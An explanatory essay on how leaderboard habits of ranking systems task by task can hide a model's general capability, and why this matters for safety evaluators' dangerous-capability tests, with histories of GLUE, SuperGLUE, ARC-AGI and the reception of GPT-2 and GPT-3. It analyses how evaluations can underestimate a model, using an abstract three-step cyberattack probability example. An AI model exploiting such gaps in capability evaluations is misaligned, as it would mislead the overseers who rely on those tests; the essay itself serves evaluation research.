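# How leaderboard norms hide general capabilities from safety evaluators

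## What a leaderboard is and how machine learning came to rely on it

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by their score on a benchmark. The best score reported so far on a benchmark is called the state of the art (SOTA), and a paper that makes a SOTA claim reports a new record. Since the late 1980s, researchers and their funders have relied on these records to decide which methods deserve money, attention and a place at the main conferences.

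For most of that time, each record was for a single task, such as transcribing speech or labelling photographs. This suits a system built for one task better than a system that does many tasks passably but holds hardly any records. Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, started out roughly like the second kind.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, was for a short time the best-known leaderboard in language research. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled it from nine existing tests of English comprehension. In one, a system judges whether sentences are acceptable English. In others, it decides whether a film review is favourable or whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The number of training examples ranges from about 393,000, for judging whether one sentence follows from another, down to 634,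 for working out what a pronoun refers to.

To enter, a team ran its system on the test items for all nine tasks and uploaded the answers to the GLUE website. The organisers kept the test data for four of the datasets private so that entrants could not score their own answers. The site computed a score for each task and ranked teams by the plain average of the nine scores.

The organisers wanted to encourage general systems. They put no limits on how a model worked, but they expected that anyone who trained nine unrelated models from scratch would do poorly on the tasks with little training data. In their own trials, a single model trained on all nine tasks together did slightly better than separate models.

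GLUE scores rose much faster than the organisers had planned for. An early OpenAI model called GPT reached 72.8 and Google's BERT reached 80.2. By July 2019 the record was 88.4, above the 87.1 the organisers took as the human level. GLUE was approaching saturation, the point at which the best systems score so close to the maximum that a benchmark can no longer distinguish them.

Several of GLUE's creators also built its replacement. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and added six from an open call that drew about thirty proposals. Each task had to be beyond the systems of the time but solvable by most college-educated English speakers. A typical item gives the sentence "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and asks which caused it, the sun rising or someone cutting the grass. Teams could submit at most twice a day and six times a month,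 which made it harder to fit a system to the hidden answers by trial and error.

Entrants could use any method, and the organisers did not require a system to share anything across the eight tasks. A team could therefore train eight separate models and enter them as one row. The organisers did much the same for their main baseline. They trained a separate copy of BERT on each task's examples and reported an average of 69.0, against 89.8 for people. So the row labelled "BERT", on a leaderboard for general-purpose language understanding, gave the average score of eight models, each specialised for one task. Microsoft's DeBERTa later raised the record to 90.3, as the AI Index (2021) reported, and models had surpassed the human average within two years of the launch.

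### From speech contests to conference reviews

Before the mid-1980s, AI research had nothing like a leaderboard. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history that draws on 45 interviews, describes rival schools that could not agree on what would count as progress. Their main funder, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), gave eminent researchers large grants for decades with very little oversight. Then the commercial boom in hand-coded rule systems collapsed, and much of the money disappeared. Speech recognition already had a poor reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline.

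In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager, proposed a contest. Teams would build systems to transcribe speech, DARPA would test them on recordings the systems had never encountered, and the team with the most accurate system would win the grant. Every team had to share its methods. The contest format was officially named the Common Task Framework, but participants who disliked it called the contests "bake-offs".

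Sears's colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987, with two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system of hand-written rules. BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that learns from data which words are likely. Theory-minded linguists had dismissed this method as "dumb engineering", but it won narrowly in 1987 and easily the next year, when five more teams competed. Word accuracy was a crude measure, since it counted every word equally, but two years of contests settled a dispute that the two camps had not resolved by argument.

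The format spread from there, and its four parts have barely changed since. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists them as a defined prediction problem, a dataset split into training and test portions, a metric, and a public ranking. David Aha, a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes how datasets that double as benchmarks became central to applied work and remained so for decades.

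The most famous result came in 2012 on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. A neural network called AlexNet had an error rate more than ten percentage points lower than any rival method. Koch and Peterson point out that its design was close to that of a 1989 network. The difference was scale. AlexNet had 60 million adjustable parameters instead of 10,000, which graphics chips made practical. Neural networks were out of fashion at the time. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a contributor to *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalls a stigma around them and thinks it took a striking result on a benchmark everyone understood to change minds.

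The best argument for leaderboards is that twice, in 1987–88 and in 2012, a public score cheaply rescued a method that respected people had written off. Leaderboards also exposed methods that worked only on examples their inventors had chosen. The rankings have been surprisingly robust too. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay by a researcher who accepts most of the standard criticisms, reports that the order of models on ImageNet largely carries over to other image datasets, even to one designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. The scores do not carry over, and a model that is 90% accurate on one dataset may be much less accurate on a similar one. This matters for safety testing because people there usually want to know whether a model can do a certain thing at all, and its rank is a poor substitute for that.

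As benchmarking succeeded, state-of-the-art (SOTA) results gradually replaced theoretical novelty as a necessary but not sufficient condition for acceptance at the major conferences, according to Koch and Peterson. Freiesleben and Zezulka call outperforming the state of the art the field's "iron rule", a phrase they take from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. The rule does not hold across all of computer science. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight researchers. All three who worked on language said that reviewers expect a comparison with the current best, while those in human–computer interaction and in systems and privacy felt no such pressure. The sample is tiny, but complaints from elsewhere are consistent with it. In *Position*, a paper at one of the field's largest conferences, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) was still asking reviewers not to reject work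 mainly because it sets no record.

Critics inside language research attribute reviewers' desire for record scores to how conferences assign reviews. Conferences receive thousands of papers and send many of them to people who do not know the topic. An author who expects such a reviewer needs evidence that anyone can check, such as the best score in a results table. The critics also think the field lost planners like Wayne and his colleagues, who chose tasks with long-term goals in mind. A student with a conference deadline instead chooses whichever leaderboard looks beatable.

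Koch and Peterson call the outcome an "epistemic monoculture", a research community with one main approach and one measure of merit, predictive accuracy. They counted methods in some 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues and found that work on neural networks grew rapidly from 2013 while work on the alternatives did not grow. The monoculture also changed how papers reported results. Machine learning papers once commonly included a learning curve, which plots a system's accuracy against the number of examples it learned from, but tables of final accuracy largely replaced it. In hindsight this loss looks unlucky, because the most interesting thing about the first large language models was their ability to do a new task from very few examples, and the standard results table had no column for that.

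Despite the monoculture, leaderboards probably sped up the arrival of general models. Bigger networks scored better, so companies chasing records built bigger networks, and those networks turned out to be general. Koch and Peterson themselves say that work on narrow commercial tasks brought the field closer to its original dream of general AI than free exploration had. If leaderboards did harm here, it was to people's judgement of general models.

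By 2025, benchmark results had largely moved from journals to company announcements. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, found that 11 developers highlighted 231 different benchmarks across 139 model releases that year. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Developers still advertise their scores, but each now chooses which tests to report instead of entering a shared leaderboard, as they did with GLUE.

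### Specialists and generalists

The leading entries on GLUE and SuperGLUE relied on fine-tuning. A developer first trains a large model on a large amount of ordinary text, which gives it a broad but unfocused command of language. A team then fine-tunes the model for a particular task by training it further on worked examples (SuperGLUE supplied 9,427 for its yes-or-no questions), which changes the model's internal parameters. The fine-tuned model does that task much better and may do others worse. For the next task, the team starts again with a new copy of the original model.

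Few-shot prompting does not change the model's parameters. The user puts a few worked examples in the input, such as four short passages, each with a question and the right answer, followed by a fifth passage and question without an answer. The model continues the pattern by answering the last question. The same model can translate English into French if the input instead contains a few lines of English with their French translations. OpenAI's GPT-3 made this method widely known in 2020. Most users today ask for what they want without giving examples.

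A specialist is a system tuned for one task, while a generalist is a single system that does many tasks without separate tuning for each. General capability is competence across many different tasks, including ones the system wasn't built or tuned for.

When specialist and generalist systems appear in one column of scores, their scores measure different things. The specialist's score reflects the model, thousands of task examples, and whatever its engineers learned while tuning it. The generalist's score reflects what the model did when prompted with a few examples. A reader choosing a method for that one task can ignore this difference and take the higher score, but the difference matters to a reader who wants to know which system is more capable overall or what either might do if put to an unexpected use.

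### Safety evaluators and the case against leaderboards

Safety evaluators study unexpected uses of models. These people and organizations run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could give serious help in causing large-scale harm, for instance through cyberattacks or biological weapons. The large developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have teams that test new models and publish the results in a system card, a report on a model's tests, abilities and risks. The UK and US governments have their own evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose staff helped DARPA introduce formal evaluation to AI research. METR, an independent nonprofit in California, is best known for measuring how long a task AI agents can complete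 on their own.

These bodies adopted much of the existing benchmarking practice. Many of their tests are ordinary benchmarks, with fixed items and a scoring rule, and the results feed into official decisions. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026) gives as examples the article of the EU's AI Act that defines when a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk, and Inspect, the UK institute's testing software.

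What can an evaluator conclude from a low score? Freiesleben and Zezulka have a compact way of putting the problem:

M(F) ∧ A → I

Here M(F) is the measurement, the scores of a set of models F; I is the conclusion someone wants to draw; and A is the set of extra assumptions that the conclusion needs. A modest conclusion needs only mild assumptions. For example, the average error on a test is a good estimate of the average error on the rest of a larger pool if the test items played no part in training, are a fair random sample from that pool, and are numerous enough. Broader conclusions need more assumptions. Safety evaluators most often want to make a rule-out claim, which says that a model lacks a given dangerous capability. To infer this from a low score, they have to make two assumptions that the score itself doesn't support: that the items cover the ways in which a person could really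 do harm, and that the model performed about as well as it could have.

The case against leaderboard habits rests on two claims. The first is that researchers judged systems by records on single tasks, and so underrated models that were broadly competent but not the best at anything. The second is that safety evaluators adopted the same habit, so their tests for dangerous capabilities can underestimate a generally capable model.

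Either claim could be true without the other. Safety evaluators compare a model with a threshold rather than rewarding record scores, and the models they test have been generalists for years, so the evaluators may have escaped a bias that affected conference reviewers in 2019. Or the reviewers may have judged well, and a safety test may still miss an ability because the testers gave the model poor tools or too little time. A more common complaint about leaderboards is that they make models look better than they are, partly because test answers leak into training data. If that effect is the larger one, an evaluator who trusts a benchmark score is more likely to overrate a model than to underrate it.

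## How ranking systems task by task hides a generalist

Write S(m,t) for the score of system m on task t. The record on task t is

L(t) = max over m of S(m,t)

Taking only the highest score on each task removes the information about which system achieved it. Ten records on ten tasks could belong to ten different systems or all to one, and the list of scores would be the same.

Suppose ten specialists each score 90 on their own task and 20 on the other nine, and a developer then releases a generalist that scores 80 on all ten. The generalist ranks first on none of the tasks, so task-by-task rankings can hide how broadly capable it is.

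| | Ten specialists only | With the generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Record on each task | 90 | 90 |
| Best average held by one system | 27 | 80 |
| Most tasks any one system passes, at a pass mark of 75 | 1 | 10 |

The generalist does passable work on all ten tasks, whereas the best earlier program could handle only one, and it nearly triples the highest average score achieved by a single system. But it sets no record on any task, so a reviewer who looks only at records would see no progress. GPT-3, in 2020, was a less clear-cut example of such a generalist.

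Real leaderboards list more than the top entry, so the generalist would appear in second place on all ten, and anyone who compared the rankings would notice it. But a translation researcher has little reason to read the speech rankings. Averaging the tasks into one leaderboard doesn't necessarily help either. Under SuperGLUE's rules, the ten specialists could enter together as one row, average 90 and beat the generalist by ten points.

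### A job that needs several skills

Suppose a harmful job needs three of the ten skills in sequence. In a cyberattack, these might be finding a flaw in a program, writing code that exploits it, and moving through the victim's network. We treat the scores as success rates and assume for now that success at each step is independent of success at the others.

A specialist in one of the three skills completes the job with probability 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036. The generalist completes it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, about fourteen times as high. A competent person who uses the right specialist at each step does better than either, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729.

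Independence is a strong assumption, but the comparison between the single systems holds without it. No matter how the failures cluster, the generalist's chance is between 0.4 and 0.8, and the specialist's is at most 0.2.

The figure of 0.729 is more fragile, because it holds only if the person never gets a handover wrong. The person has to choose the three systems, turn the output of one into usable input for the next, and notice when a step has failed. Three steps involve two handovers, so if each goes right with probability h, the whole chain works with probability 0.729 × h². This drops below 0.512 once h is under about 0.84, so a person who gets more than about one handover in six wrong would do better with the generalist. This comparison generously assumes that the generalist makes no handover errors of its own.

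For a skilled and well-staffed team, the list of records is a good summary, because the team can pick the best system for every step and the records measure how good each step can be. A second-best system that does everything adds little. The list misleads about people who can't combine the systems themselves, since the generalist takes them from 0.036 to 0.512 without changing any record. Breadth matters most when users lack the ability to combine systems, so an evaluator who wants to know how much it matters has to decide who will be using the model.

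### Performance and capability

The arithmetic so far rests on the assumption that each score is a reliable fact about a system. Burden (2024) also questions that assumption in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, which separates performance-oriented evaluation from capability-oriented evaluation. The first reports how well a system did on a particular test, and the second tries to infer the properties that made it succeed on some items and fail on others.

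In his notation a task M is a set of instances, and a few parameters pick out each one. His running example is a maze, where the parameters are the width, the height, the layout of the walls and the position of the goal. A distribution p fixes how often each kind of maze turns up in the test. The expected result of system π on maze μ is ψ(π,μ), for instance the fraction of its attempts that reach the goal in time. Performance-oriented evaluation reports the average of these results, weighted by how common each maze is:

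Ψ(π,M) = Σ p(μ) ψ(π,μ)

Capability-oriented evaluation would report something like the largest maze the system can reliably solve. Imagine a system that solves every maze up to 20 squares across and none that is larger. It scores 90% on a test where nine in ten mazes are within that limit, and 10% on a test where only one in ten is. "20 squares" describes the system correctly in both cases. It also predicts whether the system will solve a new maze of 15 squares or of 30, which neither percentage does. Burden thinks prediction is the whole point of evaluating anything, and that seems right for a safety evaluator, because a rule-out claim is a prediction about what people will fail to do with the model after its release.

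The drawback is that someone has to know what makes an item hard. It is easy to guess that size matters for mazes, but much less obvious what makes a cyberattack hard to plan. Real tasks also usually draw on several abilities at once, so a failure doesn't show which ability was missing.

This matters more as systems become more general. A chess program has only one task, though even there Burden asks how to interpret a program that beats the world champion and loses to an amateur. A language model's tasks have no such boundary because users can combine them at will. Burden's example is solving an equation through poetry in Latin. Each new way tasks can vary multiplies the number of test items needed for the same coverage. With ten settings for each kind of variation, three kinds require 1,000 items and six require a million, so no collection of benchmarks can keep up.

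Burden applies this point to HELM, a large suite of benchmarks for language models that he rates among the best. HELM covers many kinds of task, and its makers ran more than 30 models through it. But its only dataset for sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text is favourable, consists of English film reviews, and both of its summarisation datasets consist of news articles. A high summarisation score therefore shows that a model can summarise news. It is reasonable to guess that the model can also summarise academic papers, but HELM does not test this.

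Burden calls the field's fixation on leaderboard scores "benchmark blindness". His main charge is over-optimisation, and he says explicitly that leaderboards' failure to capture breadth is a lesser problem. A leaderboard ranks all systems by one number, researchers tune their systems to raise that number, and it then stops tracking the ability it stood for. He imagines a program that has no grasp of sentiment but might still do quite well on film reviews by working out which film a review is about, looking up the film's average rating online and answering accordingly.

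That program's score overstates its ability. Burden's argument therefore supports the view that benchmark scores are weak evidence about ability in either direction, but it doesn't show that they tend to understate it. The case that they do also depends on the ten-task example, which concerns only breadth.

Burden is also sceptical of the phrase "dangerous capability". He argues that writing malware is one use of general programming ability, which can also be used to defend a network. If he is right, a model can become better at hacking without being trained to hack. He also says evaluators should look for the circumstances and incentives that lead to dangerous behaviour, instead of for the capabilities. That is less convincing where the worry is misuse, because the incentive then comes from the user.

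José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, had drawn a similar distinction a decade earlier in *AI Evaluation* (2014). The usual, task-oriented approach used human judges, benchmark problems or contests between systems to measure how well a system did the task it was designed for. The less common, ability-oriented approach described a system by its cognitive abilities. *Just aware enough* (2026) restates his advice as a rule of thumb that specialised systems should be tested on tasks and general systems on abilities. Nearly every system was specialised in 2014, so task tests worked well enough, but evaluators kept using them after general systems appeared.

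### Chollet and the ARC-AGI tests

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, complained that the field had largely ignored Hernández-Orallo's recommendations. He wanted to separate skill from intelligence. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and the ability to learn chess is useful for learning much else, so we can infer broader ability from a person's skill at chess. The same inference fails for machines, because engineers can give a program as much skill as they like by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data. Chollet concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence, unless the task itself consists of learning many new tasks.

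"On the Measure of Intelligence" defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill. The definition accounts for the range of tasks, how much they differ from what the system has seen before, and how much built-in knowledge and experience the system needed.

The scores in the ten-task example don't show how the generalist acquired its skills. It might have scored 80 on all ten tasks because it had a lot of training data for each, in which case its breadth may end at the tenth. Or it might have learned each task from a handful of examples, in which case it would probably manage an eleventh. The difference matters a great deal for jobs that nobody thought to test, but hardly at all to an evaluator worried about one particular act, because a skill does as much harm however it was acquired. Chollet accepts that a task score is the right measure when the task is all one cares about.

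Chollet built a test, now called ARC-AGI, to go with the definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The third version, released in March 2026, consists instead of small games without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets out the scoring, which compares the number of moves a system needs in an unfamiliar game with the number people need.

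Systems now score close to the maximum on these tests. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24.03%. A year later the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch, according to The Decoder. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. It needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The organisers plan a fourth version for early 2027 to test whether systems can invent new ideas.

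Even a test designed to detect generality can miss it. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports that the best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026 was 7.78%. The model with that score, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, but someone who saw only the score would not have guessed this. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the shortfall to the test software.

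The test can also make a narrow system look general. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard after training from scratch. Such a model presumably does little besides grid puzzles. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the broader worry that the tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, attributes a score of 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 to many separate design and training choices, which is how teams usually climb leaderboards.

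Chollet's distinction holds up better than his ARC test does. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on the ARC puzzles differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency, which a ranking by accuracy alone would not show. But learning new puzzles quickly is different from doing many kinds of work competently, and an evaluator needs to know about both.

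### Whether breadth is only a sum of skills

A sceptic could reply that breadth is just a list of narrow skills, so anyone who has tested the skills doesn't need to measure breadth. Chollet traces this idea to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, who pictured the mind as a large collection of special-purpose programs. Burden discusses a related worry, that talk of a "capability" treats an abstraction as a concrete thing.

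The sceptic is largely right about the ten-task example. Every figure in the table follows from the full grid of scores. An evaluator who kept the grid would need no further test, but a list of records doesn't preserve it.

A plain sum, however, is the wrong way to combine scores when a job needs several skills together. A system with success rates of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 has the same average as one with 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4, but it completes a three-step job with probability 0.512 rather than 0.4. A sum of tested skills also can't predict an untested one unless systems that are better at some skills tend to be better at others. Statistical indices of general capability depend on this correlation, and whether it exists is an empirical question. Burden replies similarly to the worry that general capabilities are abstractions. Gravity is also an abstraction, and scientists keep it because it predicts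 what will happen. A general capability deserves the same treatment if it helps predict results on new tasks.

The sceptic's best point is that an average can hide a gap in a generalist's skills. If one of the generalist's ten scores drops from 80 to 10, its average falls only to 73, but its chance of completing a three-step job that needs that skill falls from 0.512 to 0.064. An evaluator who looked only at the average would badly overrate the model for that job, and would have to test the skill itself to find the gap.

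## How GPT-2, GPT-3 and later releases were read when they came out

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020. These were the first widely known language models that could attempt almost any task a user could describe, but on most standard tasks they scored well below systems tuned for the task. If judging systems by benchmark records hides general capability, we should see this in how people responded to the two models. Several people wrote long responses at the time, so we can check what standard each applied.

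### GPT-2

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, complained that existing systems were "narrow experts rather than competent generalists". They suspected that this was largely because each system was trained on a single task. Their own model was trained only to predict the next word on ordinary web pages, which happen to contain examples of many tasks. For example, when a page quotes a French remark and then translates it, a model that has learned some French will predict the English better.

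GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 8 million web pages, which OpenAI found by following links that Reddit users had rated well. OpenAI tested the model without training it on any of the tasks, though for some tasks it put a few examples in the input. To get a summary, it added "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") to the end of a news article and kept the first three sentences the model wrote.

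| Task | GPT-2 | Best comparable system |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage | 55 | close to 89 |
| Summarising news articles | 21.4 | 32.8 |
| Translating French into English | 11.5 | 33.5 |
| Answering factual questions | 4.1% | 30–50% |

GPT-2's summaries barely outscored three sentences picked at random from the article, which scored 21.0. Radford and colleagues called the model's performance without task training "far from use-able" in practice.

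Even readers who cared only about records had something to credit in GPT-2. It beat the previous best on seven of eight tests of predicting text, which was what it had been trained to do. It also scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 pronoun puzzles, seven percentage points above the old record.

The table also doesn't show how little preparation GPT-2 had for the tasks on which it scored low. The team had removed non-English pages from the training text, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French, some 500 times less than similar translation systems used. GPT-2 translated badly, but it is surprising that it could translate at all. On the factual questions, the record holders searched documents for the answer, while GPT-2 had only what it had learned in training. Alec Radford, the first author, tried 100 of the questions from memory and got 14 right. GPT-2's 4.1% is still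 poor next to his score, but the gap is less extreme than the one between GPT-2 and the record holders.

Two writers who later disagreed sharply about GPT-3 both thought highly of GPT-2, and neither cared much about its place in the rankings. Much of the public argument in 2019 was about OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model for months because it might be misused. There is little sign, then, that low task scores led close observers to dismiss GPT-2.

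### GPT-3's scores

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which kept GPT-2's design almost unchanged but was more than a hundred times larger. It had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. The team left fine-tuning for future work and tested the model with an instruction alone, with one worked example, and with as many examples as would fit in its input, usually 10 to 100. They also trained seven smaller versions to see how size affected the results.

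"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested GPT-3 on SuperGLUE with 32 examples of each task. When a task has two measures, the table gives their average, as the SuperGLUE leaderboard does.

| SuperGLUE task | Fine-tuned record | Fine-tuned BERT-Large | GPT-3, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a cause or effect (COPA) | 94.8 | 70.6 | 92.0 |
| Filling a gap in a news story (ReCoRD) | 92.9 | 71.7 | 90.7 |
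| Working out what a pronoun refers to (WSC) | 93.8 | 64.6 | 80.1 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 91.0 | 77.4 | 76.4 |
| Questions with several right answers (MultiRC) | 75.3 | 47.1 | 53.0 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) | 92.5 | 71.7 | 69.0 |
| Whether a writer endorses a claim (CB) | 95.4 | 79.7 | 63.8 |
| Whether a word means the same in two sentences (WiC) | 76.1 | 69.6 | 49.4 |
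| Average | 89.0 | 69.0 | 71.8 |

GPT-3's score was mediocre by the leaderboard's standards, 17 points below the record and about three above BERT-Large, a model from 2018. But the eight specialized models behind BERT-Large's score were trained on about 125,000 examples in total, while GPT-3 was given 256. GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to beat BERT-Large's average score.

The average also hides how uneven GPT-3's results were. It came second on the COPA leaderboard but did no better than guessing on WiC, even after the team tried several phrasings. The three tasks where it fell furthest short of the record, RTE, CB and WiC, all involve comparing two pieces of text and account for about 60% of its total shortfall. On the other five tasks, it averaged 78.4 against BERT-Large's 66.3. Much of the low score therefore came from one weakness, which Brown and colleagues pointed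 out.

Results on other benchmarks were similarly mixed. GPT-3 set a record on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, among systems that answer without looking anything up. On RACE, a set of English exams for Chinese schoolchildren, it was 45% behind the record. The most informative result is probably its score of 81.5, with no examples, on the passage-reading test where GPT-2 had scored 55. This was a large gain in about a year, but a reader who compared GPT-3 only with the record saw a system that was still behind.

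The GPT-3 paper included a rough measure of breadth, a plot of the model's average accuracy on 42 benchmarks against model size. The average rose steadily with size, and it rose faster when the prompt included examples. The team warned readers not to treat this average as a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself. The AI Index reprinted the plot the following March.

### Arithmetic, scrambled words and invented words

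The team also made up tasks that were unlikely to appear in the training text. For arithmetic, they wrote ten tests of 2,000 problems each and counted only exact answers. With examples in its input, GPT-3 got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80.2% of three-digit additions and 94.2% of three-digit subtractions. Its accuracy fell to about 25% with four digits and under 10% with five. The next-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got about half of the two-digit problems right and less than 10% of everything harder.

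An obvious worry is that GPT-3 had memorised the answers. The team searched the training text for the three-digit problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Many wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which they read as a sign of real calculation. That point is weaker than it looks, because a program that had memorised single-digit sums and never carried would make the same mistake. Such a program, however, would get only about 55% of two-digit additions right, since 55 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits add up to less than ten. GPT-3 got all of them. (The 13-billion-parameter model's score of about half is roughly what a program that never carried would get, though nobody has to conclude that this is what it was doing.)

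Another test inserted a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word and asked for the original word. GPT-3 succeeded 8% of the time with only an instruction, 45% with one example and 67% with a hundred. Here the examples clearly taught it something. It could not reverse the letters of a word under any of these conditions.

The invented-word test was the smallest. The team defined a made-up word and asked GPT-3 to use it in a sentence. Told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 wrote that "we screeghed at each other for several minutes" and then went for ice cream. The paper shows six sentences. A person wrote the first as an example, and GPT-3 wrote the other five, all of which are plausible.

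### "GPT-3: a disappointing paper"

The blogger nostalgebraist (2020) published his response, *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, within days. He had fine-tuned GPT-2 on at least eleven collections of text and ran a Tumblr bot that used it to write posts, so he was not a sceptic about language models.

He thought GPT-3 was just a bigger GPT-2. He argued that GPT-2 had shown people how much a larger model could do, and that everyone already knew this by 2020. He also disliked the GPT-3 paper's focus on benchmarks, which he thought OpenAI had chosen to impress language researchers. He admired GPT-2 for being good at so many things that it made caring about "question answering" as such seem petty.

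After complaining about leaderboards, he used GPT-3's leaderboard score against it. He wrote that earlier models of the same family had outgrown GLUE, whereas GPT-3 was "so little of an advance" that it didn't even do well on SuperGLUE. But if benchmark scores were a poor guide to what was impressive about GPT-2, a middling score was weak evidence that GPT-3 was a small step.

At least one commenter called the SuperGLUE result their biggest takeaway. They had read glowing praise of GPT-3 but not the paper, and had fully expected the model to set a record. nostalgebraist himself replied that the comparison wasn't like for like. This is only one comment, but it is as clear an example as any in the discussion of someone thinking less of a general-purpose model because it didn't set a record.

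One of his better objections was that OpenAI presented GPT-3 as learning new tasks from examples in its input, but its SuperGLUE score barely rose after the first example. This is fair, although whether the remaining gain seems small depends on the comparison. According to Brown and colleagues, going from one example to eight helped GPT-3 about as much as roughly 500,000 extra training examples helped BERT.

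He was also puzzled that the team gave GPT-3 fifty solved problems in the arithmetic tests, since anyone who can add doesn't need that many examples to recognise addition. He thought the model might have learned ordinary arithmetic from its training text, in which case the examples should hardly matter. Or it might be able to learn the rules of any formal system from examples, which would be astonishing in a language model. He proposed testing it on fake arithmetic in which the symbols had new meanings. If it did about as well, the second explanation would be right. The paper had no such test. It does report that accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 65.5% with one example to 80.2% with fifty, so the examples mattered somewhat, but it doesn't show why.

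He also thought the invented-word test deserved far more than five completions. Earlier systems had trouble with this kind of task, and linguists use it to study children. OpenAI had carefully measured performance on about forty other tasks, most of which interested him less, but treated this one as minor.

### The argument in the comments

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, responded to the objection that GPT-3 was "just a bigger GPT-2". He said the GPT-2 paper had in effect predicted that the same design would become more impressive and more general as it grew, and that OpenAI had now confirmed this. Another commenter said the result raised their confidence from about 60% to 90% that language models would keep improving with scale. The objection matters to someone looking for a new idea, but a forecaster should find it alarming, or at least informative, that making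 GPT-2 bigger was enough to produce these gains.

The essayist Gwern Branwen was harsher. He noted that half the graphs in the paper, including some that nostalgebraist had missed on his first reading, compared results with different numbers of examples. He said nostalgebraist mostly minded that OpenAI had neglected his favourite tasks.

The longest exchange was with a commenter called dxu, who asked what GPT-3's results implied about still larger models. nostalgebraist replied that on many tasks performance had levelled off below the record and looked unlikely to reach it. For practical use, he expected that "fine-tuning will always be preferred", because in his own work a few days spent preparing training examples produced better results than anything he could do without them. dxu listed eight tasks on which performance had stayed flat or erratic as models grew and then improved sharply.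 A flat curve might therefore mean that the model was still too small. nostalgebraist looked at the graphs again and thought the patterns were noise.

Each of them was right about some of the graphs. The CB set used for such plots has fewer than 60 questions, so a few lucky answers can produce a jump. But the arithmetic tests had 2,000 problems each, which gives a standard error of about one percentage point, and three-digit addition went from under 10% to 80% in one step. The WiC curve, which he had called flat, also turned out to be a poor guide to the model's ability. A later commenter reported that someone had closed half of the gap on WiC by rewriting the prompt, with no fine-tuning.

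dxu's more uncomfortable charge was that nostalgebraist had made no firm prediction beforehand, so calling the results unsurprising cost him nothing. He answered that he would have predicted steady improvement, and that fine-tuned models would still win by a large margin on most tasks. He compared himself to a dog owner reading a clumsy study that shows dogs have empathy. The owner doubts the study's methods and has no doubt at all about the dog. In other words, part of the reason he was unimpressed by GPT-3 was that he already rated GPT-2 very highly.

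nostalgebraist later thought the post had held up well. He still believed that OpenAI's talk of learning from examples had confused people, and that the paper had mostly repeated what BERT could do, when GPT-3 could probably do new things. He withdrew his complaint about the name and his claim that this was about the least interesting paper of its kind imaginable. He also admitted a larger mistake, which was assuming that nobody would seriously use few-shot prompting and that OpenAI was only using it to study the model. He was "blindsided" when the company began selling access to GPT-3 soon afterwards.

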